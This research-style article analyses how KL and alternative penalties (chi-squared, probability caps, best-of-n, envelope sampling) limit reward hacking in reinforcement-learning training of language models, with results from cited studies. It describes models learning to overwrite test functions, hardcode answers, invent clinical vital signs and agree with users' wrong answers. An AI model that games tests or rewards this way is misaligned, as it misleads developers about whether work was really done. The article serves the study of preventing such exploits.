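Even a base rate of zero gives no protection here. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the optimal policy can give positive probability to responses that the reference model never writes, if they earn the highest reward. What the reversed penalty does prevent is the complete loss of honest behaviour. At β = 0.04 and Δ = 1, the optimal policy still behaves honestly 4% of the time, compared with about one time in 70,000 under the standard penalty. (Some training code may penalize the reversed divergence by accident, depending on how it estimates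 the KL term.)

The chi-squared divergence is the sum of π²/ρ over all responses, minus 1. That sum is the average of π/ρ under the policy, whereas the KL divergence is the average of log(π/ρ). Raising the exploit's probability from one in a million to one half multiplies it by 500,000. Half the policy's samples then have that ratio, so the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000.

Below the threshold, the exploit's share under a chi-squared penalty is

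p + p(1−p)Δ/(2β),

which grows in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially. With β = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the one-in-a-million exploit reaches a share of only 0.05%.

### Matching the honest improvement

That comparison makes the chi-squared penalty look better than it is, because at the same β it also limits honest learning much more. A fairer test is to tune each penalty to allow the same honest improvement, then compare what happens to the exploit.

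Suppose the reference model solves a task honestly 1% of the time, uses an exploit with a reward of 1 once in a million attempts, and otherwise fails with a reward of 0. For each penalty, we set β so that the optimal policy would solve the task 95% of the time if the exploit didn't exist.

| Reward for the honest solution | Exploit's share, standard KL | Exploit's share, chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
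| 0.8 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 0.05% |

If the exploit earns slightly more than an honest solution, the chi-squared penalty reduces the exploit's already low share by a factor of about five. The penalty helps much more when the exploit earns much more than any honest solution.

A chi-squared penalty on whole responses also leaves the policy little room to change its wording. The optimal policy must do at least as well under the objective as the reference model, so its chi-squared divergence is at most the reward range divided by β. The KL divergence is at most ln(1 + chi-squared), because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.001, the optimal policy therefore stays within 6.9 nats of the reference model. The policies that Wolf and colleagues trained under a weak KL penalty moved as far as 200 nats.

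### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) developed a version of direct preference optimization with a chi-squared penalty. They replaced ln(π/ρ) in the loss with π/ρ + ln(π/ρ) and clipped extreme values.

The change corresponds to a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence plus β times the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of the loss. With both terms, the threshold for the one-in-a-million exploit is about 500,000, of which the KL term contributes only 13.8.

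Under the mixed penalty, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as probable as it is under the reference model, where R is the reward range. The corresponding limit for a KL penalty is exp(R/β). At β = 0.04 and R = 1, the limit is about 26 for the mixed penalty and 7 × 10^10 for the KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They measured how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

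| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared version | Win rate, original method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (β = 0.05 and one training pass), the difference is within the noise. The chi-squared version is much more robust when the penalty is weak or training is long, but with β = 0.005 it never matched its own result at the standard setting. The experiment measures general over-optimization on one small model and does not track a rare exploit.

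That robustness has a drawback in the theory, because even with a perfect reward model, the learned policy may fall short of a better policy by an amount proportional to β times the better policy's average ratio π/ρ. The average ratio is 2 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives half the time, and a million if the reference model gives that answer one time in a million.

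### Penalizing the square root

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different question: when does a higher proxy reward guarantee a higher true reward? They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation c on the reference model's behaviour, and measure each in its own standard deviations. Their theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared) ].

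A policy that uses the one-in-a-million exploit half the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, whose square root is 500. With a correlation of 0.5, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward has risen by more than 433 standard deviations. If the policy stays close to the reference model, a modest rise is enough.

The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of the square root of chi-squared from the proxy reward. In the two-class case, this square root is (q − p)/√(p(1−p)), which is linear in q. The exploit's share therefore stays at p until Δ/β reaches the threshold of about 1,000, then jumps to 1. Under the standard KL penalty, the share jumps this way only in the limit as p approaches 0.

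Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments, including simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and insulin dosing for diabetes. They compared KL and chi-squared penalties on two distributions. One is the policy's choice of action in each situation, which language-model training usually penalizes. The other is the occupancy measure, the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each situation.

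The results depended more on which distribution was penalized than on which divergence was used. In the insulin task, the reference policy scored −72.6 (all scores in thousands). Penalizing the occupancy measure gave −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL. Penalizing action choices gave −74.8 with chi-squared and −73.4 with KL, both slightly worse than the reference policy. Under the action penalties, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels.

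For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two distributions are the same. In the chatbot test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training raised the score to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, but lowered it to 9.16 with no penalty. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 over five random seeds.

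In three of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward. The best chi-squared penalty achieved 84% of the improvement those policies made in traffic control, 86% in the insulin task and only 16% in the pandemic simulation. These figures use the coefficient for each penalty that scored best on the true reward, which developers would not normally have.

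### Capping the probability ratio

A cap of M on the ratio π/ρ limits an exploit to at most p × M of responses, whatever its reward. With a cap of 100, the one-in-a-million exploit can appear in at most one response in 10,000.

To maximize expected reward under the cap, the policy gives the highest-scoring responses M times their reference probability and works down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as sampling from the top 1/M of the reference model's responses. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, called a quantilizer, in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). For any nonnegative cost, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times the reference model's. Sampling from the top 1% raises the limit to 100 times.

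*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody can be sure that any particular apple is. The paper also notes that it is hard in practice to estimate how harmful the base distribution's mistakes are and to decide how much risk to accept.

A cap works well if honest success is already common. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model writes an honest fix 39% of the time and tampers 1% of the time. A cap of 2.5 raises honest fixes to 97.5% and tampering to 2.5%, with no failures left. The best KL-penalized policy produces honest fixes 91.1% of the time and tampers 6.3% of the time.

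On a hard prompt, the same cap allows hardly any learning. If the reference model succeeds honestly once in 10,000 attempts, a cap of 2.5 limits success to once in 4,000.

The cap has to apply to the probability ratio of the whole response, because a cap of 1.1 on each token's ratio lets the probability of a response grow by a factor of a million within 145 tokens.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the exploit scores highest, it is selected whenever it appears in the sample, which happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. This probability reaches one half at n ≈ 0.69/p. Selection depends only on the ranking of rewards, so the size of Δ has no effect.

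Best-of-n also caps the probability ratio, because it makes no response more than n times as probable as before. With n = 16, the one-in-a-million exploit has a probability of at most 16 in a million. In the two-class case, while the exploit is still rare, best-of-n matches the tilt at β ≈ Δ/ln n, which is 0.36 for n = 16 and Δ = 1.

The protection disappears if developers repeatedly train the model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs. If the imitation is exact, k rounds are equivalent to best-of-n^k sampling from the original model. With n = 16, five rounds are equivalent to drawing about a million samples, and the exploit takes over in the fifth round with a share of 65%.

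In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) study a softer rule that draws one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As n grows, this rule approaches the tilt. For finite n, an exploit takes over only if Δ/β and n are both large enough. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and experiments, that the softer rule reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

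Their analysis measures reward as a percentile of the reference model's responses, and this alone changes the KL threshold substantially. If the one-in-a-million exploit ranks highest, its percentile is barely above that of the best honest responses, however large its raw score. Under the tilt its share is approximately 1 − exp(−p/β), the same as for best-of-n with n = 1/β, so takeover requires a β below 1.4 × 10^−6. Converting to percentiles removes the exploit's large reward advantage, along with that of any honest answer far better than the rest.

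### Tempering the reference model

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, change the reference model's role in the tilt. They raise its probabilities to a power α, which gives a policy proportional to

ρ(y)^α exp(r(y)/β).

An α above 1 sharpens the reference model towards its most probable responses, and an α below 1 flattens it. For two individual responses, the reward advantage the rarer one needs to become more probable than the other is multiplied by α.

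This does not carry over to classes, since the power applies to each response separately. Suppose the exploit has N_E equally probable variants and honest behaviour has N_H. Takeover then happens when

Δ/β > L + (α − 1) × [ L − ln(N_H/N_E) ].

Sharpening raises the threshold only if the bracket is positive, meaning a single exploit response is less probable than a single honest one. But a short script that exits early with a success status may well be more probable than any particular wording of a 400-token fix, even if early exits are rare as a class. Sharpening would then lower the threshold. For example, if the one-in-a-million exploit has a single form and honest fixes have a billion, α = 1.5 lowers the threshold from 13.8 to 10.4.

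Wang and colleagues fit α and the weight on the reward to a small set of questions with known answers, then use the fitted values when the model generates a response, without further training. They tested this on multiple-choice science questions, using 200 for fitting and 4,041 for testing. The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 63.4% correctly when sampled normally, and the proxy reward was artificial, with adjustable accuracy.

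Combining the model with the proxy reward generally worked better than using either alone. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, the fitted weight on its reward became negative, so a high reward counted against an answer. A version that did not allow negative weights gave the poor reward zero weight, which left accuracy the same as the model's own.

They also pooled the probabilities of four small language models to choose among up to 200 candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 60.1%, slightly above the 59.4% of the strongest best-of-n baseline. With the much stronger Phi-3.5-mini, it rose only from 81.5% to 83.9%, below the 84.5% that best-of-n reached.

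These results concern errors common enough to show up in 200 questions. A one-in-a-million exploit would almost certainly be missing from that data, so the fitted weights would reflect how reliable the reward is on ordinary responses.

### Rare exploits and rare excellent answers

Like the standard KL penalty, the other rules use no information about whether a high score is deserved. A rule that keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit below one in 10,000 does the same to an equally rare legitimate solution with the same score.

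Huang and colleagues illustrate the choice with an example in which an ordinary answer has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. One has a true reward of 1, and the other is worthless, as are all remaining answers. With n = 1,000, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the data contain neither rare answer. The reward model then has no basis for telling them apart and may assign the reward of 1 to the worthless one.

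At β = 0.05, the KL-penalized optimum puts 96% probability on whichever rare answer the reward model favours. The mixed chi-squared penalty puts 0.5% on that answer and keeps the ordinary answer at 99%. If the reward model favours the worthless answer, the average true reward is 0.02 with the KL penalty and 0.50 with the mixed penalty. If it favours the excellent one, the averages are 0.98 and 0.50.

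When the reward model is equally likely to be right or wrong, both penalties therefore average about 0.50. The stricter penalty is better if rare, high-scoring responses are more often exploits than real successes, or if an exploit does more harm than an ordinary failure. The first condition is plausible for test tampering on tasks the model can almost never solve. In a search for new proofs or algorithms with a reliable checker, a strict penalty would mostly block the answers being sought.

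### Labelling the responses that training would favour

Better information about the true reward can separate the two cases. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which leaves the KL penalty unchanged and uses a small number of expert labels to correct the reward before the final training run. The method also specifies which responses to show the experts.

Labelling the reference model's ordinary responses would rarely catch a rare exploit. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore start by optimizing a policy against the uncorrected reward, which makes overrated responses common. For each response, they then take the highest probability it would get from tilting the reference model by any reward function within a set distance of the uncorrected one. These maximum probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, form the envelope. In practice, the method draws responses from the optimized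 policy and accepts the less probable ones at a higher rate, so that a few highly probable exploits don't use up all the labels.

Their theory includes a case with one good output and K bad ones. The reward overrates every bad output by the same margin, and the bad outputs have a combined base rate of p. The result applies when the margin divided by β is at least L (the takeover condition) and β is small enough for the envelope to reach the bad outputs. For K = 100 and p = one in a million, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to find all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability. Even 71 million labels on the reference model's own responses would probably miss at least a tenth of them.

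In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An automatic judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs, so a note could score well by inventing them. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's scoring instructions. After 128 training updates, averaged over three random seeds, the results were:

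| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Reference model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the trained model was hardly better than the untrained one.

A second experiment used trivia questions in which the user first states a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time, and the judge rewarded agreement. The exact tilt at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate stayed above 33% with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels on answers from the envelope. Each label replaced the judge's score for that answer, and there were only 116 answers in total, so the experiment tests the effect of choosing which answers to label, not whether a correction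 carries over to new ones.

Envelope sampling can preserve a rare excellent answer, because an expert who recognizes it can confirm its high score. The method works only if the expert can tell an exploit from a real success and the first round of optimization finds the exploit. If that round misses the exploit and a longer final run samples it, the corrected reward will still contain the error.

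## What training runs show

Training cannot reinforce an exploit until the policy has produced it, which takes about 1/p responses on average for an exploit with a base rate of p. The 325 runs in the dataset that Deng and colleagues collected for SimHack contain more than 19.3 million responses, or about 59,000 per run. The table compares what a penalty of β = 0.02 allows with what a run of that size would find, for an exploit with a reward advantage of 1.

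| Base rate | Exploit's share of the optimum at β = 0.02 | Chance of appearing in 59,000 responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 10^−12 | over 99.9% | 6 × 10^−8 |
| 10^−20 | 98% | 6 × 10^−16 |
| 10^−22 | 34% | 6 × 10^−18 |
| 10^−24 | 0.5% | 6 × 10^−20 |

The penalty prevents takeover only for base rates below 2 × 10^−22, but the run will probably miss anything rarer than about 1 in 85,000. Between those rates, a range of nearly 17 orders of magnitude, the exploit stays out of the policy because the run never samples it, not because of the penalty. Deng and colleagues drew roughly 2,100 responses per GPU-hour. At that rate, finding an exploit rare enough for the penalty to stop would take more than 10^18 GPU-hours.

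The penalty would only exclude anything that a run of this size would otherwise find if β were above about 0.09. For a run a million times larger, that threshold would fall only to 0.04.

A policy may find the exploit sooner than the expected 1/p samples, because the exploit's probability can rise above its initial value p before the policy first succeeds with it. For example, a model that learns to write its own tests for good reasons may also become more likely to overwrite the official ones.

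### How GRPO changes the reward advantage

GRPO's standardization makes the exploit's advantage change as the exploit becomes more common. If a share q of a group exploits and the rest all earn the same lower reward, the standardized advantage is

1/√(q(1−q)).

No single Δ describes the run. In a group of 16, Δ falls from 4.1 with one exploit to 2.0 with eight, then rises back to 4.1 when only one honest response is left. For the one-in-a-million exploit, the critical β falls from 0.30 to 0.145 and then returns to 0.30.

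A lone exploit's advantage also grows with group size. It is 8.1 in a group of 64, about twice as much as in a group of 16. If every response in a group fails and none exploits, the rewards are identical and the group has no effect on the policy. Some recipes use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation and so leaves Δ at its original size.

### Code that does not apply the stated penalty

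Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, usually with one of two formulas. The first is the log-ratio x = ln(π/ρ) of a sampled response. The second, which GRPO's loss uses, is x + exp(−x) − 1. It has the same average as x but usually varies less from sample to sample.

Both formulas measure the divergence correctly on average. The trouble begins when the code differentiates them to find out how to change the policy. A change in the policy alters x for each response, but it also alters which responses the policy draws, and differentiating a fixed batch of samples misses the second effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what the code then optimizes:

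- With x, the gradient averages to zero. Only ∇ln π remains, and its average under the policy is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty adds noise to training but has no average effect, whatever the value of β.
- With x + exp(−x) − 1, the extra term contributes −(ρ/π)∇ln π. Averaging over the policy's own responses cancels π and leaves −Σ ρ∇ln π, which is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(ρ‖π).

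Tang and Munos confirmed the second result on a problem small enough to solve exactly, where the policy converged to the optimum for the reversed penalty rather than to the tilt. They warn that the same mistake may affect TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training libraries.

The difference is large for rare exploits, because the reversed penalty has a critical β of about 0.5 at Δ = 1 however rare the exploit is. If a developer sets β = 0.2 to suppress the one-in-a-million exploit, it would appear in 0.015% of responses under the tilt but in 80% under the optimum for the reversed penalty.

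In a response of many tokens, summing a separate loss for each token also ignores how that token affects the divergence of later ones. This hardly matters if the exploit depends on one unusual choice and the reference model would be likely to produce the rest. If the exploit takes ten unusual choices, the loss discourages each one only when the policy reaches it, so it does not discourage the first for leading to the other nine.

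Subtracting x from the reward, instead of differentiating it in the loss, gives the right gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried both formulas in the reward and in the loss while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| KL estimate | Where the code uses it | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
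| x | Reward | yes | stable |
| x | Loss | no | unstable |
| x + exp(−x) − 1 | Reward | no | collapsed |
| x + exp(−x) − 1 | Loss, as in GRPO | no | stable |

The version with the correct gradient also gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. But its gradient is correct only if the responses come from the current policy. Many large training systems learn from responses from a slightly older policy, and then none of the four versions is exact. The experiments checked answers against known solutions, so they measured each version's effect on learning but not on exploits.

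### What shared weights do to equally rewarded exploits

Li and colleagues used their 64 multiplication problems to isolate the effect of sharing weights across prompts. Their transformer has about 100,000 parameters and answers with one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could compute the probability of every possible response at every step. For each problem, the checker gives equal reward to the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems share the same rewarded wrong answer.

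Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over problems, and the optimal policy would keep that share. After 400 steps without a penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when a different wrong answer was accepted for each problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem, the average share rose only slightly, but individual runs ended between 2% and 56%.

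This happens because training on one problem can counteract training on another. Training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely, while training on one that rejects it makes it less likely, because a rejected answer scores below that problem's average. When problems share weights, part of each effect carries over to the others, whereas with separate weights each problem would be affected only by its own training.

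In the simplest case, the model gives the wrong answer the same probability on every problem and each problem influences all the others equally. The wrong answer then becomes more likely if the share of problems that accept it is higher than the current pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, the same answer can become more likely at first and less likely later. In the actual network, the change depends on how much of the wrong answer's probability falls on problems that accept it, weighted by how strongly the problems influence each other.

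To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. A wrong answer's final share then hardly depended on how widely the answer was accepted. The theory gives only rough predictions, however. It predicted the right direction for 93% of averages over a whole setting but only 70% of individual problems, and other effects of sharing a network were about as large as the one it describes.

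The learning rate and the algorithm also change the outcome:

| Training method | Change in wrong answers' share, one problem accepts each | Change, all problems accept the same one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10 points | +3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −10 points | +60 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +21 points | +87 points |
| GRPO with sampled groups of 8 | −10 points | +66 points |

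The closed form predicts zero in every cell. A more widely accepted wrong answer always ended with a larger share, but whether its share rose or fell overall depended on the step size. Adam is a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

The prediction holds again when the KL penalty is strong enough. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 changed the drift from −10 points to zero. It also lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, mainly because training had been removing the exploit and the stronger penalty preserved it. A policy that always passed but kept the original mix of correct answers and exploits would have an accuracy of about 0.87, so roughly two thirds of the loss came from wrong answers that the penalty preserved, and the rest from failures it left in place.

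The experiment also bears on how developers should repair a checker. Li and colleagues compared two patches that each eliminate 64 errors. One removes a single wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removes a different wrong answer from each problem. At the lower learning rate, accuracy after training was 0.987 with the common answer removed and 0.909 with the scattered ones removed. At three times that learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

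These results might explain why studies of larger models disagree. With Zhang's leaky test suites, each wrong program passes on a particular task, and the share of such programs did not grow. Khalifa and colleagues used Countdown puzzles in which rewriting the test file works on every task, and this exploit took over in several models. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those models. Their own exploits were identical two-token strings that they had put into the model by supervised training.

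### Testing the equal-reward prediction on a coding model

Overwriting the tests on LeetCode problems is another exploit that works on every prompt. In one environment, the prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but not that the model can define that function itself. The model earns the same reward for passing tests it wrote itself as for solving the problem.

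Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. It solved the held-out problems in about 12% of attempts. Taking those figures as p and s, the equal-reward formula predicts that exploits will make up

0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.12) = 0.7%

of passing responses. After 200 steps of GRPO, the model hacked in 79% of its responses to the held-out problems. Exploits were therefore at least 79% of the passes, and their odds against honest successes were about 500 times higher than predicted.

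This comparison is an imperfect test of the formula because it pools easy and hard problems. If the original model could solve about a fifth of the problems and none of the others, the optimal policy would solve that fifth honestly and hack on the rest. The overall hacking rate could then be near 80% even if the mix of honest solutions and hacks had not changed on any problem.

In another 14% of responses, the trained model solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway. That leaves at most 7% in which it solved the problem and left the tests alone, down from about 12% before training. The tilt cannot explain this drop, because these responses earn the highest available reward and the tilt can never make them less common, however the problems are divided into easy and hard.

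The formula arguably doesn't cover the held-out problems, since they were not part of training. During training, however, the model also came to overwrite the function in nearly all its responses, even though it had originally solved about 20% of the training problems. Training seems to have taught it a general habit of overwriting tests, as one would expect when every problem rewards the exploit.

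The wait for a hack to be sampled explains little of the delay in this case. At a rate of 0.09% and 256 responses per step, the model attempts a hack about once every four steps. Some attempts fail, so the first successful one may have come later, but hacks took 80 to 100 steps to outnumber correct responses.

### Predicting when hacking takes hold

Deng and colleagues used the same kind of environment for most of their 325 runs. They found that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine when hacking takes over, so they modeled the whole process. Their simulator, SimHack, represents each problem by the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated responses, then adjusts the probabilities on every problem according to which responses were rewarded and how strongly the problems affect each other. They estimate the strength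 of these effects from real runs.

The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the onset of hacking under eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. Onset is the point at which hacks reach half of the responses. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much repeated runs differ.

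Both errors are exactly zero for the recipe with a low learning rate, most likely because those runs never reached the onset. When that happens, the method records the last step of training. Without that recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%, and the simulator would still have the lower average error.

Several of the patterns are consistent with the differences between the formula and practice. Sampling more responses per prompt could make hacking start earlier, and Deng and colleagues point out that larger groups are more likely to contain a rare hack. GRPO's rescaling should add to this effect, because it gives a lone hack a larger advantage in a larger group. Hacking also tended to start earlier when training began with easy problems, possibly because the hard problems then come together later, when few honest successes compete with the hacks.

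Changing the order of the training problems delayed hacking. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings, then trained real models on them. On average, hacking took hold 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings, and accuracy on honest solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The closed form cannot account for these differences because its optimum does not depend on the order of the problems.

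In a second environment, the checker accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the prompt. Most programs that passed only those examples were ordinary faulty attempts. Openly hardcoded answers were much rarer, but they dominated by the end of training. In the simulator, the spread came from particular problems on which rewarding a hack made hacking more likely on other problems. An exploit's base rate on a problem is therefore a poor predictor of how far it will spread.

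Most of the runs used β = 0.001, and a few used 0.01. At Δ = 1, both penalties are far too weak to stop an exploit that appears in a run of this size from taking over. Deng and colleagues do not report how the onset of hacking changes with β, so their results don't show whether a strong penalty would have prevented it.

### Runs with and without a penalty

In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported training open models with 32 billion parameters both without a KL penalty and with a GRPO-style one at β = 0.02. The models trained on coding problems that they could solve less than 2% of the time, and the reward depended only on passing the tests. The system prompt described several ways to cheat the tests and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat both with and without the penalty.

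The formula predicts this, but the runs were not a demanding test of it. A prompt that explains the exploit should put the exploit's base rate far above the 2 × 10^−22 needed for takeover at Δ = 1. GRPO's form of the penalty also tends towards the reversed divergence, which protects even less against takeover.

A penalty made a much larger difference in an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) judged each response against the true answer and scored it from 1 to 5. In other runs, a program checked the answer exactly and gave some reward for the right format.

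The paper's own method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward gradient. This penalty steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Policy and reward | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
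| 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, exact check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, exact check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

When trained with the judge and no regularization, the larger model ended up far worse than it started. The smaller model's judge score rose sharply while its accuracy fell from an early peak. Ackermann and colleagues saw responses full of extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The KL penalty kept the larger model from collapsing and left it 18 points better than before training. With the exact check, the same kind of penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's result by 8 points.

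The smaller model's results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.8 points. The paper gives no standard deviations for the larger model, so its exact figures are less certain, although random variation is unlikely to explain a fall to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues did not measure how often the original models wrote brackets and tags that fooled the judge. Without that base rate, nobody can tell whether the successful penalty was above the critical β or only slowed the exploit.

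Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four settings, but it gives no general guarantee either. Moya and colleagues note that the gradient's length measures how sensitive the checker's reward is to the weights, not whether the rewarded answers are correct. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could settle on an exploit if the reward is wrong over a wide, flat region, though they did not see this happen.

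### Whether the penalty is only a form of early stopping

Doubts about the KL penalty go back at least to 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how policies over-optimize reward models. Ackermann and colleagues cite that work for the observation that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. If the penalty only slows training, developers could get the same benefit by training without it and stopping sooner.

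Under the idealized update, stopping an unpenalized run early gives the same policy as a penalty, which supports that view. Real runs can differ because they may reach the same divergence by different routes.

Later experiments suggest that the penalty can do more than stopping early. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run according to its win rate during training, with or without a penalty. The final win rates against the reference answers still differed:

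| Model | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

In this comparison, a practical form of early stopping did not match the penalty, though a different stopping rule might have found a better point in the unpenalized runs.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of β values on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced exploration. The paper's alternative, SignCert-PO, suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable and leaves the policy freer to change elsewhere. It reached the highest true reward in the comparison, above every β value in the sweep, at a moderate divergence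 from the reference model.
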